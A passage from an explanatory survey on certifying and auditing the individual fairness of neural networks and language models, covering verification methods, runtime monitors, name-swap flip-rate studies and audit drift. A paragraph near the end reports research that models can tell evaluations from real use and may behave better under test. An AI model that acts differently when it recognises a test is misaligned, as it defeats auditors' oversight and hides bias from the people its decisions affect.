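Proving that a model treats every pair of similar people alike is much harder than proving local robustness, because neither person is fixed in advance. The neurons in many networks are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Near one applicant, most of them stay on or stay off, so the network is almost linear there. Across all possible applicants, any neuron may switch, and even 20 neurons have more than a million on-off combinations. The final step, which converts the network's raw output into a probability, also matters more when the proof must limit the difference between two people's probabilities, because the same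 change in raw output moves a probability of 50% much further than one of 95%. A proof that a label stays the same can ignore this step.

Verification tools begin by calculating how high and how low each neuron's value can go. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example that shows why this is not enough. Its output works out as

y = 1 − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

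with x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Each ReLU can reach 14, so this calculation puts the lowest output at −1.8. But the first reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1. The true minimum is −0.6. In larger networks such errors build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

Benussi and colleagues avoid much of this error with a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints and restricts some variables to whole numbers. The program contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and a constraint based on the fair metric links them. It represents each ReLU exactly, using variables that can only be 0 or 1 to record which part of the function applies. They enclose curved functions between chains of straight lines, which are accurate to about 0.00001 with 32 grid points. For a Mahalanobis metric, they replace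 the set of similar pairs with a slightly larger, flat-sided set. These approximations can make the computed maximum too high but never too low.

The solver splits the problem into cases, calculates an upper bound on the score gap between similar people in each, and drops any case that cannot contain a larger gap than the largest found so far. A user can stop it at any time and still have a valid certificate. If the overall upper bound is 0.06 after three minutes, no two similar people have scores more than 0.06 apart.

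During training, the same program finds the worst-case counterpart used in the fairness term of the loss. The table compares this method with SenSR and with removing the sensitive features, for pairs within 0.2 of each other under a Mahalanobis metric.

| Data | Training | Largest possible gap | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Features removed | 0.848 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
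| Adult | SenSR | 0.063 | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| Adult | Mixed-integer | 0.006 | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Credit | Features removed | 0.230 | 64.8% | 81.7% |
| Credit | SenSR | 0.024 | 68.7% | 74.3% |
| Credit | Mixed-integer | 0.008 | 69.9% | 77.9% |
| German | Features removed | 0.090 | 62.3% | 75.1% |
| German | SenSR | 0.107 | 71.9% | 70.5% |
| German | Mixed-integer | 0.002 | 71.9% | 68.5% |

On Adult and Credit, SenSR leaves a much smaller gap than removing the features does, even though its training controls only an average. Both fairness methods improve balanced accuracy but reduce ordinary accuracy by 4 to 14 points.

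A certified gap means little unless one also knows how widely the model's scores are spread, so the tiny gaps in the mixed-integer rows are less impressive than they look. Suppose a lender replaces every score s with 0.5 + 0.01 × (s − 0.5). All scores then lie between 0.495 and 0.505, and every gap is a hundred times smaller, but a threshold of 0.5 gives the same decisions. Training that penalises gaps can have a similar effect by squeezing scores towards the middle.

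Training with the mixed-integer method is also slow. For the small networks on Adult, it took between two and six hours, while SenSR took about 20 seconds. A network with a single layer of 100 neurons took nine hours.

### Splitting the problem into regions

*Fairify* checks labels instead of scores, searching for two people who differ only in a protected attribute and get different labels. It divides the possible inputs into regions, for example by ranges of age and working hours. Within a small region, many neurons are always off, so the method removes them before passing the smaller network to a logic solver. If the solver finds a violating pair in any region, the network is unfair. To prove the network fair, the solver has to rule out such pairs in every region.

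The test used 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons each. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where people share data and models. The networks predicted income, credit risk or whether a bank's customers would accept an offer. Without splitting and pruning, the solver determined whether a network was fair for only one of the 25 within 30 hours. With them, it did so for 19 networks within 30 minutes each, and for three more in longer runs. All 22 were unfair, and the other three remained undecided.

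The lopsided result partly reflects the definition, since a network fails if it treats one pair of similar people differently anywhere in the input space. One violation involved an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week, a combination that a lender may never see. The results for separate regions are more informative. In two of the German credit networks, the method reached a verdict on all 201 regions. Both networks fail overall, but one had violations in 195 regions and the other in only two.

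Some of these proofs apply only to a reduced version of the trained network. If the solver runs out of time, the method also removes neurons that were off in 1,000 simulated runs and appear unimportant. The developer then has to use the reduced network to benefit from the proof.

A developer could satisfy this basic definition without a solver by deleting the protected attribute, though proxies would remain. The study also included stricter queries that let a second field, such as marital status, vary. The solver reached an answer for 21 networks on one set of these queries and 22 on another, and again every one of those networks was unfair.

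### Building in fairness or repairing a network

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) started with a network that was easy to prove fair and tried to keep it fair during training. Proving their starting networks fair with the method from *Fairify* took between 2 and 38 minutes. These networks were not very useful yet. The one for the Adult dataset was 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

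Training then randomly changes the sensitive attribute in some of the examples. This is randomised response, a technique that surveys use to protect people who answer sensitive questions. With two groups, each example keeps its true group with probability e^γ/(e^γ + 1). The trainer aims to choose γ so that the sensitive attribute's influence on each update cancels out on average.

Zhang and Sun describe the result as a guarantee for all inputs, but their main theorem shows only that an updated network is "expected" to be fair. Even if dependence on the attribute averages zero, a particular network can still depend on it slightly, and a tiny dependence is enough for a violation. For example, if the network adds 0.001 to one group's scores and the loan threshold is 0.6, an applicant who would otherwise score 0.5995 gets the loan only if they belong to that group.

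Ma and colleagues repair networks that have already treated someone unfairly. For each person treated unfairly, their method, ProF, calculates bounds on the values that reach the network's last layer for everyone similar to them. It adjusts the earlier layers to narrow these bounds, then uses a mixed-integer program to search for changes to the last layer that give all the similar people the same decision. If it finds them, the repair is guaranteed to work for these people.

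That proof does not extend to anyone else, but the repairs seem to generalise. Across four datasets, ProF reduced measured unfairness by an average of 95.9% on the full data and 93.2% over the whole input space, compared with 71.4% and 72.7% for the best competing method. These are measurements, so they do not rule out remaining violations.

### Size limits

The size of network that a method can handle depends mostly on how much its certificate has to cover.

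| Study | What the certificate covers | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and Fredrikson | All pairs, apart from sampling error | Two layers of 128 neurons |
| Benussi and colleagues | All pairs | Two layers of 2,048 neurons |
| *Fairify* | All pairs (no network passed) | 318 neurons |
| Ruoss and colleagues | One person at a time | Encoder with 200 hidden neurons |
| Peychev and colleagues | One photograph at a time, with high probability | About 100 million weights |

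The last figure is for colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each image contains 49,152 numbers, which feed into a layer of 2,048 neurons, so that layer alone has about 100 million weights. Smoothing can handle networks this large because it only runs them and doesn't analyse their internal structure. The all-pairs version also only runs the network, so it is not limited to the 128 neurons in the first row.

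Network size is an obstacle for the mixed-integer method. The bounds for the network with 2,048 neurons per layer were still informative after three minutes, but the certified gap tended to grow with network size. Benussi and colleagues think this is mainly because the solver had too little time to tighten its bounds. Exact proofs quickly become slow even for one person at a time. For the encoder with 200 hidden neurons, an exact solver took 31.9 seconds per person and certified 92.6% of people, while a faster approximation took 1.13 seconds and certified 91.4%. None of these certificates covers a language model.

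### When the metric is wrong

A certificate can still be useful if the metric is slightly wrong. If the metric never overstates the true distance between two people by more than 0.05, a certificate for all pairs within 0.20 covers every pair whose true distance is at most 0.15. But nobody can determine the size of this error by analysing the network. That requires evidence about the people and the task, and Ruoss and colleagues warn that even a careful regulator may unconsciously build a bias into the similarity rule.

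The metric may also miss a proxy completely. Benussi and colleagues built their Mahalanobis metrics by using a linear model to find the combinations of features that predict the sensitive attribute, and the metric ignores differences in those combinations. Suppose a form has two yes-or-no fields. Members of group 1 always give the same answer to both, members of group 0 always give different answers, and all four combinations are equally common. The two answers together reveal a person's group, but a linear model finds no relationship between them and group, so the metric treats both fields as legitimate.

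A lender that approves everyone whose two answers match would approve all of group 1 and refuse all of group 0. Yet any two applicants within 0.20 of each other have the same answers in both fields and get the same score, so the largest possible gap between their scores is zero. The network would receive a perfect certificate, and giving the solver more time would not change that. Someone would have to notice that matching answers reveal an applicant's group and change the metric.

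## Tests and audits of models in use

An auditor can test a model by sending it cases and comparing the answers, even when they can't prove anything about it. Economists tested employers this way long before anyone tested a language model. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name typical of white Americans or of Black Americans, so strong and weak résumés were equally likely to get either kind. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names.

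Researchers call this a correspondence study. It is also a perturbation test, because it changes a part of the input that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. The researcher chooses the change in advance, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the most damaging one.

Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent each employer four different résumés, because an employer who got the same résumé under two names would have noticed. Their evidence is therefore about averages. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Another 8.4% favoured the white applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black applicants. Differences between the résumés, or chance, could explain some of these cases, but they can't easily explain why more than twice as many employers favoured the white applicants. Language models are easier to audit. If a model keeps no memory between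 calls, auditors can test the same file under two names as often as their budget allows.

### Searching for unequally treated pairs

A name swap tests only a pair of records that the auditor has thought of. *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) uses an adversarial attack to look for worse pairs. For each person in a test set, the attack searches for a change to the record that increases the model's loss, much as SenSR does in training. After a fixed number of steps, the auditor divides the loss on the altered record by the loss on the original and averages this ratio over the test set.

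Maity and colleagues prove that the average approximately follows a bell curve in large samples, so the auditor can calculate a confidence limit for it. Suppose the average ratio for 400 people is 1.40, with a standard error of 0.06. The lower 95% limit is then 1.40 − 1.645 × 0.06 ≈ 1.30. If the auditor tolerates a ratio of up to 1.25, the model fails. With 100 people, the standard error would be 0.12 and the limit 1.20, so the model would not fail with the same average. The tolerance of 1.25 resembles the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

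On the Adult data, the test rejected an ordinarily trained network and a model trained for group fairness, but not a model trained with SenSR. This result is encouraging for SenSR, but the test closely resembles SenSR's training. A rejection is stronger evidence than a pass, because the attack may have missed the worst pairs.

The fAux method of Castiglione and colleagues needs no search. The auditor trains an auxiliary model to predict the sensitive attribute from the same inputs that the tested model uses. At each person's record, the auditor then computes two gradients, which show how each model's output responds to small changes in each feature. If g is the gradient of the tested model's score and h is the gradient of the auxiliary prediction, the test computes

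(g · h) / (h · h),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the results. This is roughly how much the score changes when the record moves just far enough along h to raise the predicted attribute by one.

Suppose a score rises by 0.4 per unit of income and 0.3 per unit of the district index, while the auxiliary prediction of group rises by 1.5 per unit of the district index and doesn't depend on income. The test gives (0.3 × 1.5) / 1.5² = 0.2, because the score depends on the district index, which also predicts group. A score based only on income would get zero. But if income also predicted group, the test would flag a lender for using income, and someone would have to decide whether that use is legitimate. The test also requires the model's gradients, which companies that sell access to language models generally don't provide.

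### Comparing each new decision with past ones

Clemont, a tool by Gupta and colleagues, monitors a model in use without examining its internals. It stores every input with the model's decision. When a new input arrives, it searches the store for earlier inputs within a set distance and raises an alarm if any of them got a different decision. It lists those earlier cases so that a person can review them.

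The simplest search compares the new application with every stored one. For long records, it is faster to store the older applications in a k-d tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two so that a search can skip whole regions. Rebuilding the tree after each decision would take too long, so the tool keeps the newest applications in a short list, checks them one by one, and rebuilds the tree when the list is full.

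Gupta and colleagues also developed a method for the ℓ∞ distance that divides each numerical field into intervals as wide as the search radius, so two applications within the radius must fall into the same or neighbouring intervals in every field. The tool quickly finds the applications that meet this condition and runs the exact comparison only on those.

Searching the roughly 49,000 records in the Adult data with the tree took 1.2 milliseconds per decision, and comparing every record was faster. A check took at most a few seconds, even for images with about 150,000 values each.

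With one set of ordinarily trained networks, the monitor found conflicts with earlier decisions for 2.9% of inputs on the German credit data, 23.2% on Adult and 55.4% on COMPAS. With another set, the figures were 0.0%, 0.1% and 1.8%. The datasets were the same, so the difference must come from the networks or the test settings. Fairness training generally reduced the number of conflicts.

The number of alarms also depends on how long the monitor has been running, because it compares each new decision with all the earlier ones. If the radius allows incomes to differ a little, two applicants on either side of a cut-off will eventually trigger an alarm, even if the underlying score is fair. An alarm is a good reason to examine the pair, but it doesn't establish discrimination or show which decision was wrong.

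### Flip rates in language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, built 3,000 short cases in ten domains, including hiring, lending, sentencing and medical treatment. Each case calls for a decision and has two versions. In a third of the cases, the versions differ in a sign of identity, such as the name "James Smith" or "Jamal Washington". In another third, they differ in the authority behind a piece of evidence, such as a bank's top analyst or an investor's blog. In the rest, they frame the same fact differently, for example as 95% of patients surviving or 5% dying.

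The flip rate is the share of such pairs on which the decision changes. Eleven models judged about 300 pairs each.

| Model | All pairs | Identity | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
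| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority (5.8% on average) and framing (5.0%) are bigger problems than identity (2.2%). In finance, changing the source flipped 22.6% of recommendations. Those flips aren't obviously mistakes. A bank's top analyst may well provide better evidence than a blog, so a fair metric could put the two versions some distance apart.

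The identity figures come from about 100 pairs per model, so 2% means two flips, and a model with no flips could still have a true rate of 3%. Invented cases may also be too easy. Basu and Chakraborty built 200 pairs from real COMPAS records by changing the name or race, and GPT-5.2 flipped on 7.5% of them, compared with 2.0% of its invented identity pairs.

A study of call centres also found higher rates with real material. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models assess call-centre workers from 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. These assessments can affect pay and promotion.

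The researchers varied 13 things, including the worker's gender, religion, job title, past scores and politeness. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of judgments flipped. Swapping only ethnically typical names flipped 6.0% of judgments on average, and adding linguistic cues, such as a few words of Spanish, raised this to 9.7%. Information about past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of judgments. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

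The highest rates come from emergency medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) had five models rate the urgency of 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital's records on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each case included the patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs, medications and an invented first name. A second version of each case changed the gender and replaced the name with one typical of the other gender and the same race. Between 9.9% and 43.8% of the ratings changed.

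### What a flip shows

When a model's answer flips after a name is swapped, the name may not be the cause. Language models sometimes answer the same prompt differently, even at settings meant to remove randomness, and harmless rewording can also change an answer. Basu and Chakraborty measured the effect of rewording with 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant". About 5% of these pairs flipped, more than twice the average for identity swaps, so the results give no sign that these models, on the whole, react more to names than to trivial edits. Some individual models still might. A 5% baseline is clearly wrong for the three of the eleven models that flipped on only about 1% of all pairs, so each model needs its own baseline.

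One way to get a baseline is to run the same prompts again and count the changed answers. Subtracting this rerun rate from the flip rate, however, badly understates unequal treatment. Suppose a model approves an application with probability p under one name and q under another, and each run is independent. The two answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs of the first version give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second version differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two rerun rates from the flip rate leaves (p − q)².

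With p = 0.80 and q = 0.70, the swap flips the decision 38% of the time, and rerunning the same input flips it 37% of the time on average. The two people's chances differ by ten percentage points, which clearly violates individual fairness if they are at distance zero, but this adds only one percentage point to the flip rate.

The direction of the flips is much more informative. The model approves only the first name 24% of the time and only the second 14% of the time. The 10-point difference is p − q, the quantity that Dwork and colleagues' condition limits. Random flips tend to cancel in this subtraction because they are equally likely to go either way.

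In one set of runs in the triage audit, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case. The two texts should then be identical, so any remaining flips reflect the model's own instability. Young and Matthews use these runs to test whether hiding a patient's identity helps, but the runs also serve as a rerun baseline. In the table, a flip counts as against women if the female version gets the less urgent rating. The last column is calculated from the flip rate and the ratio.

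| Model | Flips, gender and name swapped | Flips, identity removed | Flips against women per flip against men | Net share of pairs against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8% |

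When the patient's gender and name were swapped, DeepSeek-V3.1's flips went against women more than twice as often as against men, while its flips on identical text were evenly split. In cases of chest pain, 91 flips went against women and 10 against men. This is strong evidence of consistent bias. The flip rate alone would suggest only instability, because swapping gender and name produced no more flips than identical text did. A comparison of group rates would also have missed the bias, because the share of patients rated 1 or 2 differed between women and men by only 2.4 percentage points, within the 5 points that Young and Matthews had set as acceptable.

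Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, almost always repeats its answer. In a separate check, only 2 of 499 cases changed when the researchers ran them again, so nearly all of its flips seem to come from the name and gender. Most of these flips cancel out across patients, but a patient whose rating is lowered would get the same lower rating every time. Individual fairness counts flips in either direction.

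Nemotron-3-Super gave different ratings 63.5% of the time to what should have been the same text, which makes it unsuitable for triage regardless of whether it treats women and men differently. Removing a patient's age may also make a case harder to rate, so these baselines are only approximate.

Young and Matthews then changed gender and name separately for two of the models. With DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the gender words flipped 11.0% of ratings, with 1.57 flips against women for each one against men. Replacing the name with another of the same gender and race flipped 9.9%, evenly in both directions. Much of the bias in this model therefore seems to come from the gender words.

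The results for Gemini are harder to interpret. Changing only the gender words flipped 19.2% of ratings and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, while changing both together flipped only 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's ratings are more stable when the name matches the stated gender. But they ran the separate changes through a different online service from the original cases, and removing both name and gender also flipped 18.0% of ratings. These three changes had nearly the same flip rate, which suggests that the switch of service caused many of the flips.

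Averaging over many wordings is another way to separate consistent bias from instability. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) used ten harmless variants of each emergency call and sampled each variant three times. In six of the fifteen scenarios, violence was already under way, and all eleven models gave these calls the priority reserved for such events, regardless of the suspect's race, gender or religious dress. All the measurable bias was in the other nine scenarios. An audit made up of clear-cut cases could therefore find almost no bias in a model that is biased in less clear-cut ones.

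A bias that persists across prompts is unlikely to be caused by the wording of any one prompt. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a hiring audit in which the differences between groups were often only a few percentage points. The differences remained when the researchers changed the evaluation prompt, described a different school district, or left out the interview transcripts.

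### Results that go out of date

Even a careful audit can become outdated if the model changes. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether results stay valid that long. Models from five providers played a venture capital investor and decided whether to fund a start-up and how much to invest. The founders differed in gender, origin and university. Each run used 36 names and 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

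Only one of the four models in the original audit, a GPT-4.1 version dated 14 April 2025, was still available under the same identifier a year later. The prompts were exactly the same, but the pattern of biases had changed. The table gives differences in funding, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university, against non-elite | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
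| French name, against white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Female founder, against male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Chinese university, against US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall change. It is much less clear which effects changed, because no single change was statistically significant once Facchini allowed for differences between individual names and for the number of comparisons. The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or put a different model behind the identifier. The outputs alone can't distinguish the two, and the 2025 records don't include the provider's label for the model that answered.

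Between the September and October runs, five weeks apart, the French-name effect moved by 0.07, about a quarter of its change over the year. The effect of a founder's gender moved about as much in those five weeks as in the whole year, so the yearly change could easily be ordinary variation. But an effect can also change significantly within five weeks. For Claude Fable 5.1, the advantage of an elite university rose from 0.71 to 0.88, an increase that remained significant after correction.

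Founders from elite universities, however, got more money in all 16 runs, across every provider and date. Facchini doesn't call this unfair, since a university may be relevant to an investment. But the result suggests that a bias found in one model can keep the same direction in later models.

The bias may change form, though. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded the two kinds of founder at rates only 7 percentage points apart, but among the founders it funded, it gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more. With its 2026 successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

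Facchini also found that no provider's contract guaranteed a stable model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in its changelog, but a lender that looked only at the model's answers would not have known about it.

### Pairs, names and tests that mislead

An audit gives no direct evidence about pairs it leaves out. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) tested six models on 1,388 vehicle claims, with the claimant described as male, female, nonbinary or not at all. Almost all the bias was among nonbinary claimants. An auditor who compared only men with women would have concluded that the models were nearly fair.

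Flip rates also miss any difference in treatment that doesn't appear in the recorded decision. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked GPT-4 and LLaMA for career advice under different identities. Both models were equally likely to help across identities, but the tone of their answers, including sentiment, politeness and hedging, differed systematically.

Names are an imprecise way to signal a group because they can also suggest age, religion or social class. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers called back 2.2% of applicants named Aisha and 9.6% of those named Ebony, compared with 7.9% of those named Emily. The study found little evidence that social class explained the overall racial gap, but with only a few names per group, one unusual name can shift the result. Facchini used three ChatGPT-generated names for each combination of gender and origin, and nobody checked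 what people would infer from them. Using more names helps. So does changing one signal at a time, as Young and Matthews did.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use with accuracy well above chance, though less reliably than people could. A short invented case with a conspicuous name and a forced choice is easy to recognise as a test. Results from such cases can mislead. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, for example, anti-bias instructions worked only on simple prompts, though it is unknown whether the models recognised those prompts as tests.

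An auditor can reduce this risk by taking real applications, changing one detail in each and sending them through the lender's usual system among ordinary requests. A runtime monitor uses no invented cases, but it can compare two similar people only after both have applied.
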